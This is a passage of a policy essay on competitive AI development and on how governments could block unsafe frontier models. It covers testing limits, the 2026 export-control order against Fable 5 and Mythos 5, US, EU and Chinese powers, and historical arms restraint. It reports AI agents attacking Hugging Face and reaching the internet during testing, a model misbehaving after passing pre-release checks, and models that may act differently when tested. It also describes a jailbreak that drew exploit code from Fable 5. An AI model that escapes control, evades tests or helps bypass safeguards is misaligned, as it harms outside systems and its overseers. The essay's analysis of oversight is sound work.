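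METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows that evaluators can publish embarrassing findings about a company that gave them access. But it also supports Karpf's main point, because OpenAI decided which dates and questions the investigation would cover. His objection is about who has authority over the evaluators, and a law that gave them access and protected their funding could address it. Amodei wants governments to require other frontier developers to match Anthropic's commitment.

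Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, made a broader accusation in September, writing that tech companies have a long history of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists and trade associations to do the opposite. OpenAI's record partly supports this. In May 2023, Altman told a US Senate hearing that a new agency should license the most capable models. In August 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. OpenAI argued that such rules should be national, which is consistent with Altman's testimony, but Congress had not passed any. Developers also differ. In 2025, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a milder California law that requires large developers to publish their safety policies.

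Companies can sincerely want a rule that binds everyone and still fight one that would burden them more than their rivals. So their requests for help are better evidence that they feel competitive pressure than that they would accept any particular limit. Companies also seem to disregard danger sometimes without being forced to. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking into outside systems. A rival's progress may have been one reason, but better internal decisions might have prevented the problem without any coordination.

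### The race to the top

Amodei has long answered premise 2 by arguing that competition can also improve safety. Anthropic's strategy is to show that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that rivals have to compete on safety as well. He calls this a "race to the top".

Published safety policies are a good test of whether developers hold back on their own, because rivals copied them. Anthropic released the first in September 2023, OpenAI released an initial version of its own that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. By 2025 about a dozen companies had one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists, among their shared features, a commitment to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before adequate safeguards are ready.

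Anthropic's example was only one reason these policies spread. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments persuaded 16 companies to promise to publish such policies, and several of the later policies resulted from that promise. Companies also give up little by publishing a policy, so the spread of these policies does not show that rivals would copy a practice that loses them customers or takes months of work.

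The commitment to stop demanded the most of developers and proved the least durable part of these policies. Anthropic added its exception for careless rivals in 2024, Google DeepMind and OpenAI adopted comparable ones in 2025, and Anthropic then abandoned the pause commitment that had made its policy distinctive. Nobody has shown that the companies took these exceptions from one another, but the sequence resembles Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, in which players copied unsafe choices as well as safe ones.

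Open concern about racing has not spread far beyond the frontier developers. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies, including all of the top 100. Almost none acknowledged racing to deploy AI at the expense of safety as a risk, although experts had rated it among the most severe. Among the general-purpose AI developers in the sample, 15 percent acknowledged misalignment and 85 percent acknowledged discrimination. The sample excludes developers that were not publicly listed, and most of the documents were collected in early 2026, before the summer's incidents. A company may also manage a risk without mentioning it in public. Still, when so few companies discuss racing, customers and investors can hardly reward those that avoid it.

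Accepting embedded evaluators will test developers' restraint more than publishing policies does, because a company must give up some secrecy and the evaluators could expose serious failures at awkward moments. Karpf notes that Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's essay. The accord that OpenAI and xAI signed less than three weeks later provides only for an outside auditor to assess a company's controls, which could mean a short visit that the company itself arranges.

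## What it takes to block an unsafe system

An evaluator inside a company can discover that a model is dangerous and still have no way to stop the company from using it. A power to block would supply the missing authority. Whether such a power can work, as premise 5 requires, depends on four questions:

- At what stage can the holder of the power step in?
- How much evidence does the holder need?
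- Who decides?
- Which developers, and which copies of a model, can an order reach?

A bad answer to any one of these questions can make the power to block a system useless. For example, excellent tests are of little use if the regulator first sees a model after it has escaped, and a shutdown order achieves little if other people have copies of the model.

### The stage at which the power applies

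Checks at release are the easiest to enforce, because everyone can see when a company puts out a new model, but they often come too late to prevent loss of control. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them, and the agent that reached the live internet in September was in training. A model could also do damage without leaving its developer's network. If a misaligned model writes the code that trains its successor, it could pass on its aims or weaken the successor's tests months before a customer uses either model.

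The earliest way to block an unsafe system is to limit training. A government could, for example, require a permit for any training run above a certain amount of computing power. A model that is never trained can't escape or be stolen, and large runs need huge data centres, which are hard to hide. But nobody can test a model before it is trained, so the regulator has to rely on a forecast. Computing power is a crude basis for that forecast, because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less of it, and new tools can make an existing model more dangerous.

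A regulator could solve part of this problem by pausing a training run at intervals to test the partly trained model. OpenAI has proposed that developers produce safety documentation before continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run. This would create natural points for such tests, provided that someone other than the developer could stop the run from continuing.

Limits on internal use matter most for recursive self-improvement. Before internal use begins, there is a working model to test, and the company has not yet given it access to valuable code and computers. But internal use often has no clear beginning. If a researcher asks a half-trained model to fix a bug in the software that tests it, the researcher is partly testing the model and partly relying on it. A law would have to draw a line, perhaps where the model can change code that other people use, and the regulator would need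 staff or monitoring inside the company to know when the company crossed it. Customers wouldn't notice the limit, but it would set back a company in a race because its researchers would have to keep using an older model.

A developer can take a model it hosts offline within hours, but once it has published the weights, ordering it to withdraw the model removes only one copy out of perhaps thousands. The check before publication is therefore the last one that can work, and it needs to be stricter than the check on a hosted model. Testers should assume that someone will retrain the model to remove its safeguards, since anyone who downloads the weights can do so.

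### What tests can establish

Testers can show that a model is dangerous by getting it to do something dangerous once, but no number of harmless results can prove that it is safe. If a model misbehaves in none of 3,000 independent trials, testers can be 95 percent confident that it misbehaves less than about once in 1,000 tasks. A popular model might handle 100 million tasks a day, so a rate of one in 1,000 would mean 100,000 failures a day. To rule out a rate of one in a billion with the same confidence, testers would need about three billion trials.

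Even that calculation assumes the trials resemble real use. A model may recognise a test and behave better in it, and testers may never find the instructions or tools that bring out a dangerous ability. Anthropic's pre-release checks missed the misalignment that Mythos 5 later showed when it attacked real systems. METR found that OpenAI's agents together did things that one agent probably could not have done alone, so testing them one at a time would have understated the danger.

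Any regulator that relies on tests will therefore block some safe models and allow some unsafe ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose developers submit 100 models, of which 5 are unsafe. A test catches 80 percent of the unsafe models and wrongly flags 10 percent of the safe ones. It stops 4 unsafe models and about 10 safe ones, and it lets 1 unsafe model through.

This test is useful because it lowers the share of unsafe models from 5 percent of those submitted to about 1.2 percent of those approved. But about 70 percent of the models it blocks are safe. Developers would complain, with some reason, that the regulator was usually wrong when it blocked a model, and the regulator might lose political support just for using its power as intended.

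Adding a second test doesn't remove the problem. Even if the second test is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, somebody has to decide what happens when the tests disagree.

| Rule (illustrative figures) | Unsafe models stopped, out of 5 | Unsafe models let through | Safe models stopped, out of 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test only | 4 | 1 | about 10 |
| Block only if both tests flag the model | 3.2 | 1.8 | about 1 |
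| Block if either test flags the model | 4.8 | 0.2 | about 18 |

Requiring two flags to block a model resembles making the government prove that the model is dangerous, since ambiguous cases go ahead. If one flag is enough, ambiguous cases wait, as they do when the developer has to show that its model is safe enough. In the example, blocking on either flag stops 1.6 more unsafe models and about 17 more safe ones than requiring both. That is worthwhile if letting an unsafe model through does more than about 11 times as much harm as holding back a safe one.

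A ratio as high as 11 would be hard to defend for most software, but it looks far too low for a system that might cause a permanent loss of control, so the case for putting the burden on the developer is strong. Regulators still have to decide which models belong in that category. A reasonable compromise is to shift the burden when a model gains abilities that would make loss of control possible, such as finding and exploiting flaws in well-defended systems without help.

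However, developers cannot be required to prove with certainty that a system is safe, because none could do so and the requirement would amount to a ban. The second test may also add less than the table suggests, because a model that can deceive one set of testers could probably deceive another.

### Who makes the decision

Speed and independence are hard to combine in one decision-maker. A cabinet minister can act within hours but may know little about AI and has political interests. A judge is more independent but has to learn the technical facts from the two sides, which can take months. An expert agency with enough staff might combine some of the strengths of both.

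According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a requirement to test models before release would bind developers only to the extent that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, could keep up with every frontier release. The institute also questions whether private assessors are the right choice. There are only about five frontier developers to cover, so government testers could be faster and more independent than a private industry that has to start from scratch.

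Governments could also divide the decision between an official, who might order a halt of a few days, and a court or agency, which would then decide whether to extend it. A mistaken order would delay a developer by days instead of months, and a correct one might come in time to stop a dangerous model from spreading. But officials would still need to know what justifies the first order. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticises proposals from California and Congress for assuming that someone can recognise an imminent catastrophe and act on it. It also asks whether anyone has tested the shutdown procedure. That seems a fair question, since OpenAI's own staff needed hours to stop a single run in September.

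### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government has already forced a frontier model offline, although Congress had never passed a law for that purpose. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was sold to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

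Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 pm on 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received an order to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

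The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). Stan (2026) adds that it appears to be the first time Washington has forced any commercial AI product offline (*US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

#### The legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a single company, confidentially, that it now needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the department cited. One covers exports for military-intelligence purposes to users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, yet the order applied to foreign nationals from all countries. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential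 to national security.

The harder legal problem is whether using a model counts as receiving an export. US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Someone who prompts Fable 5 gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or source code. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release.

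The government could reply that a foreign company might collect enough of the model's answers to train a copy, so access amounts to release. This argument is weak, according to the essay, because the rules exclude finished software from deemed exports even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. On 23 June, Legion Legaltech sued to challenge the order, arguing among other things that access is not a release. The government lifted the controls a week later, but that did not settle whether it had the authority to impose them.

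#### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic complied but published its objections the same day. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the officials' letter gave no details of their concern, and they described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic thought the bypass was narrow. Testers had spent thousands of hours looking for one that would unlock a wide range of cyber abilities, and none had succeeded. The company also believed that no developer could make a model completely resistant to bypasses. It argued that treating a narrow bypass as grounds for a recall would essentially halt all new frontier releases.

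Later tests supported Anthropic's view of the evidence. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. They included Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result. But it reports that CAISI's researchers also tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

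*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless, describes the government's best defence: if officials believed that a bypass could give foreigners dangerous cyber abilities, the conservative course was to stop access first and settle the technical merits later. This is reasonable when evidence is scarce and delay could be disastrous. It is less persuasive when a few days of testing could show that the same abilities are available elsewhere, and the suspension lasted much longer than that.

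#### How access returned

On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* quotes the letter, which covers the organisations' foreign employees and still describes those employees' access as a deemed export. The Commerce Department therefore made an exception without giving up its disputed reading of the law.

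The government lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests. It blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, share information about misuse quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

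The company also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for judging such bypasses. Under its proposal, a bypass would score higher if it gave attackers abilities they could not get elsewhere, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to use, and was easy to find. Amazon's technique would presumably score low on the first criterion. Had officials and developers agreed on such a scale before June, they could at least have debated the technique using the same criteria.

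#### How the case answers the four questions

The government acted after the models were released, although its order also restricted some internal use because it covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The evidence was a report about one bypass, and officials had no published standard for judging it. The Commerce Department decided without warning the company. The order cut off access to two models for users in every country but did not apply to rival models that could do the same things.

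The case is mixed evidence for premise 5. It shows that a government can get a popular hosted model switched off within hours. But Anthropic cooperated and had complete control over its model, so the case doesn't show what would happen if a developer refused or if the model had already spread. The concern was also that people would misuse the model, not that it would act on aims of its own.

In the same statement, Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe deployments through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The two sides reached what Fortune describes as a fragile truce (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), but it did not provide such a process. The government later made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, also without a dedicated law.

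### The powers of Europe and China

The European Union has a dedicated law, the AI Act. Under Article 93, the European Commission can tell the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict access to it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, either itself or through independent experts. A provider that refuses a measure risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

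These enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026, and the Commission is not known to have used them to withdraw or recall a model. They mainly concern models already on the EU market. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches that market, so the Commission would have had little direct authority over a breach like the one at Hugging Face if the agents had used a model that was not on sale. American developers must comply with the Act to sell in Europe, but they can leave the European market and continue elsewhere.

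China checks generative AI services before the public can use them. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, require companies to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities if they offer the Chinese public a service that could influence public opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, can in effect block a launch by withholding registration.

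This power is much more routine than the EU's, and companies face it every time they launch a new public chatbot. But its purpose is largely to control content, including political content, so a chatbot that avoids forbidden subjects could pass and still be misaligned. The measures also exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in China, which leaves out most internal use. China has shown that a state can require approval for hundreds of AI services, but the approval is little evidence about the risk of losing control.

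### Bills before the US Congress

Most existing American rules for frontier developers concern disclosure. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus, including in state bills, that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. These rules can reveal that a developer has broken its own policy, but they don't by themselves let anyone stop a dangerous model.

By December 2026 members of Congress had proposed much stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most serious, none of which has become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, which is a recent change. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described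 a Senate draft that would let the government block models but would also override state AI laws.

The FRONTIER Act has existed in two versions. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) announced the original in July. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, explains that this version would have let the government suspend a model's development as well as its deployment. It would also have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version would not override stronger state laws. The revision sets no binding federal safety standards, so developers would have less warning of what might lead to a block.

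Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model, which puts the burden on them to show that it is safe enough. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Like the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act relies on independent organisations to evaluate models.

The SAFE AI Act goes further on both the stage at which models are tested and the evidence used to judge them. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), followed by a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use as well as before release. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed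 unacceptably dangerous under the government's standards. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people, which would give them a reason to be careful even when the evaluators missed something.

The draft's main weakness is timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months later, in July 2028 if Congress passed the bill in January 2027. Until then, the Secretary could halt a model without much of the testing that should inform that decision. The government was in roughly the same position when it acted against Fable 5.

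A narrower bill from July deals only with emergencies. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Representative Ted Lieu's proposal would require companies to be able to shut their models down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so in certain situations. Requiring companies to build the switch in advance is valuable because a legal order to stop is of little use if a company has never worked out how to stop every copy of a model at once.

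### What Anthropic has proposed

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aircraft, which regulators can ground until they meet high safety standards. He proposed mandatory third-party testing for any model above a threshold of computing power. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk in one of four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. He wanted the power limited to those areas, with safeguards against arbitrary or political decisions.

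Aviation regulation is a good model for the procedure, but an AI regulator would have to approve systems with much less understanding than an aviation regulator has, at least for now. Engineers have a mature theory of why wings fail, and they can load a wing until it breaks. Nobody has a comparable theory for predicting when an AI model will act on unintended aims.

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in the autumn sets a much more specific threshold. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators would register with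 the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

The draft would have prevented an order like the one in June, if Anthropic's account of the bypass is right. But the "imminent" condition is hard to meet for loss of control, because a misaligned model that waited for a good opportunity might show no sign of imminent harm until it was too late to block it. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that the government would also have had to convince a court. Anthropic said it would rewrite the draft's wording on overriding state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

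Amodei (2026) took a stronger position the following month. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines legislation based on five principles: compulsory risk assessments, tests and audits of models, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit that keeps recursive self-improvement from becoming complete, and a slower pace for the frontier as a whole. He considers a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable. But he thinks federal law should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits.

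In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI closely, agrees with Amodei about state laws and liability but is much less satisfied with the strategy behind Amodei's essay. He thinks even the best practice Anthropic hopes to spread through the industry is still "woefully inadequate", and that the company speeds up the race by trying to lead it.

A speed limit would let the regulator slow a developer whose models' capabilities were growing faster than anyone could check them. Unlike the other powers, it would not require the regulator to find a dangerous model first. The SAFE AI Act draft would let CAISI require developers to set and keep to limits on the growth of their models' capabilities, or on what goes into developing them. CAISI could also require a specified level of meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this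 would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

Each way of setting the limit has a weakness. Developers can measure a model's capabilities properly only after training it, and by then it may have exceeded the limit. They know their computing power in advance, but better methods can make up for a limit on it. If computing power doubled in a year, the most a law allowed, and new methods tripled what developers got from each unit, effective computing power would grow sixfold. A rule requiring human oversight is harder to get around with better methods, but people who must approve thousands of changes a day may stop reading them. A regulator would probably need to combine all three.

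### The lawsuit against frontier development

Opponents of the race have also asked a court to intervene without waiting for Congress. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, November 2026). The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

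Unlike most of the bills, a court order could stop development and not just release, but it would bind only the defendants. The lawsuit would also rely on laws written for ordinary commercial misconduct, which generally require private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property. The judge would have to define which models count as too advanced. The leaders' warnings show that the companies knew of a risk, but they don't prove that continuing the work is unlawful.

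The table sets the main powers side by side. The bills and the Anthropic draft are still proposals, and the lawsuit is undecided.

| Power | Stage | Evidence | Who decides | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export-control order of June 2026 | After release, with some effect on internal use | A report of one bypass, with no published standard | Commerce Department | Two models from one company, for users everywhere |
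| EU AI Act | Mainly after a model enters the market | Evaluation by the Commission or its experts | European Commission | Models on the EU market |
| China's generative AI rules | Before public launch | Security assessment, largely about content | Cyberspace Administration of China | Services for the public in mainland China |
| MONITOR Act | Before release | Independent evaluation, with approval required | Regulator in the Commerce Department | Developers subject to US law |
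| SAFE AI Act | Before internal use and release, with possible limits on the pace of development | Government tests against government standards | Commerce Secretary, with CAISI setting limits on pace | Developers subject to US law |
| FRONTIER Act | Development and deployment in the July version | Independent evaluation, with no binding federal standards in the revised version | Regulator in the Commerce Department | Developers subject to US law |
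| Anthropic's draft bill | Release or use | Imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries | The government, if it can convince a court | Developers subject to US law |
| California lawsuit | Development | The non-profits' case that the companies' practices are unfair | A court in San Francisco | The companies they sued |

Only the SAFE AI Act combines a check on internal use with government testing and possible limits on pace. Existing powers apply mostly at or after release, when they are least useful against loss of control.

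### What one country cannot reach

The US government can order Anthropic to stop, but it cannot directly stop a developer in China. A country can keep foreign models out of its market, which protects its people from those models' mistakes and from some misuse, but not from a system that escapes from a foreign data centre and attacks computers around the world.

If foreign developers are six months behind, a country that blocks a dangerous model at home may still gain up to six months to strengthen its defences or negotiate. It gains no time if the dangerous ability is already widespread. Kimi K2.7 could do everything that Anthropic tested from Amazon's report, so the June order gained no time against those abilities, though it may have done so against the more advanced abilities of the underlying model.

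Theft could remove the lead at once. A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to ignore its safeguards. If the developer obeys a shutdown order, the stolen copy can still run. If the thief publishes the weights, finding the thief won't stop others from using them. Amodei's June proposal therefore includes strong security standards for model weights, which have to be in place during training, before a theft can happen.

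Distillation is harder to prevent because it can use the same access that ordinary customers have. A developer sends a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The new model acquires some of the stronger one's abilities, but not necessarily its safeguards. Suppose a company had used 1,000 accounts, each sending 1,000 questions a day to Fable 5. In the three days before the shutdown, it would have collected 3 million answers. Withdrawing Fable 5 would have stopped the collection, but would not have removed what the company's own model had already learned.

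*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports that three US security agencies accused companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Sources disagree about how much distillation helps these companies. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) cites an unnamed US official who said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. The article also cites two people familiar with the Chinese developers, who said it was one factor among several. If the two people familiar with the developers are right, blocking American models before release would slow Chinese developers, but they would keep making progress through their own research.

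## Whether the race can be stopped

If a country blocks its own developers, foreign ones may carry on, so some people conclude that trying to stop the race is pointless. Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the entire economy, argues this in detail in its essay *The future of AI is already written* (2025). Drago quotes the essay at length in *Technocalvinism* to rebut it.

### The argument that AI is inevitable

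Mechanize argues that inventions appear soon after their preconditions do. It estimates that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. It also points out that when Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, they had independently developed irrigation, street grids, currency and tax bureaucracies. Mechanize reasons that if isolated societies reach the same solutions, people can choose only whether to build a technology themselves or wait for others to do it.

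Many countries have restricted nuclear power, but Mechanize argues that this was easy because coal, oil and gas could do the same job at a similar cost. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. Mechanize thinks AI is more like the weapons because it could raise productivity in almost every kind of work, so a country that refused it would quickly fall behind.

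Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, made a political version of the argument on 8 September 2026. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, as Curi and colleagues report. He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI.

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have also committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count cited in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026). The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items. Companies with obligations like these need their AI revenue to keep growing. To stop the race, rival states and companies would have to give up the same large advantage at the same time while suspecting each other of cheating, and the companies would have to do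 so against their investors' wishes.

### Three claims that people run together

People who call AI inevitable may mean any of three things:

- Somebody will develop very capable AI eventually.
- Nobody can change how fast it arrives.
- Nobody can prevent unsafe uses of it.

Mechanize's evidence mainly supports the claim about eventual development, and Mechanize concedes in its essay that delaying or regulating a technology "may be possible". Societies that converge over thousands of years can still adopt the same technology centuries apart. Drago notes that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport.

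A delay of a few years could matter a great deal if safety researchers used it well. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) suggests that people often treat a temporary delay as no delay at all. Suppose researchers need five more years to learn how to control very capable AI, and an international limit has a 10 percent chance of collapsing each year. The limit will almost certainly fail eventually, but it has about a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵) of lasting the five years.

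The $3 trillion is also weaker evidence about the pace of development than it seems. Data centres can earn money by running existing models, so a limit on training more capable ones would not leave them idle. The limit would mostly hurt companies that had borrowed money expecting much better models.

Preventing unsafe uses of AI is a separate problem from stopping its development. Chemists will keep discovering drugs whatever governments do, yet regulators keep most new drugs away from patients until trials show that they are safe enough. But a drug regulator can succeed even if some people sell illegal pills, because each pill harms only the person who takes it. If a single unsafe AI system could cause loss of control, anyone with the power to block such systems would have to catch nearly all of them. The claim that nobody can prevent every unsafe use forever is therefore much more plausible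 than the claim that nobody can slow AI down.

### Technologies that people have held back

Grace lists valuable technologies that people have slowed because of worries about safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food and human cloning. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace also doubts that economic pressure is as strong as people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year.

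Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, describes many more cases in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on "death dust", a radiological weapon. States started or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and most ended without a bomb. Maas also has a longer list of about 160 candidate cases, but he says many of them need much more analysis.

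Some of these cases are weak evidence of restraint, because governments also drop projects that are expensive or don't work. Maas agrees that the motives are hard to separate. But he argues that people also underestimate restraint, because they remember the weapons that exist, forget the ones that nobody built, and assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked.

Maas isn't very optimistic about restraint in AI. States and companies have found it easier to hold back when a technology took a long time to develop and had no profitable use along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. AI earns money at every stage, and many companies are building it. Public opinion may have become more favourable to restraint since he wrote. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 50 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use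 of AI, up from 37 percent in 2021.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, calls holding back "capability restraint". A single developer can use its lead over rivals to do safety work for as long as the lead lasts, or it can drop out of the race, which leaves everyone else racing. Several developers can also hold back together, and Carlsmith is more hopeful about this within one country, where a government can already regulate them, than between countries. He wants people to build the means of slowing down before they decide to use them. He argues that in some realistic scenarios humanity survives only by slowing down, so people who rule it out altogether are planning to die in those scenarios.

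### How belief in a race can create one

Bessent treats China's behaviour as fixed. But if the race is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to pause as long as the other does too, an official who announces that China will never pause gives China a reason not to pause. Carlsmith warns that such predictions can be self-fulfilling.

The same belief affects domestic law. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) describes how politicians and companies use the race as a reason to remove safety rules, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that the leads they hope to gain don't last, citing the performance gap between American and Chinese systems, which shrank from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. The narrow gap also supports Bessent's position, since a country whose rival is so close behind would soon lose its lead if it paused alone.

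Grace argues that racing may not be the best response even if a rival is certain to race. In one of her models, the rival puts all its effort into speed. A player who does the same has an even chance of finishing first, and a player who puts everything into safety has no chance. But half of that player's safety work also protects the rival's system. With Grace's illustrative numbers, which give unaligned AI a 7 percent chance of causing doom, the player should work only on safety, because making the rival's system safer is worth more than the chance of winning with an unsafe one.

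Grace says her models probably aren't very good, and this result depends on the rival using the safety research. But there is a precedent for sharing safety technology with a rival. Rendall and colleagues point out that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Neither side wanted the other to launch one by accident.

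### Four attempts at restraint

#### Biological weapons

In 1969, President Richard Nixon ended the American programme to make biological weapons. Germs were unpredictable on a battlefield, and the United States already had nuclear weapons, so it gave up little. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons, but it has no inspectors.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical business and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The West learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.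 Biopreparat's deputy head, Ken Alibek, later wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too, until he visited their former weapons sites in 1991.

Almost every country has now joined the convention, and no government openly defends having biological weapons. But for about 20 years the convention failed to stop the state with the largest programme. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, and the convention still doesn't have one.

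#### Nuclear weapons

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed the Baruch Plan. Under the plan, an international authority would control all dangerous nuclear work, from uranium mining onwards, and could inspect any country. No state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first. It also didn't want inspectors on its territory, and it was building its own bomb. If it had accepted the plan and the Americans had then broken their promise, it would have been permanently behind. The negotiations failed, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

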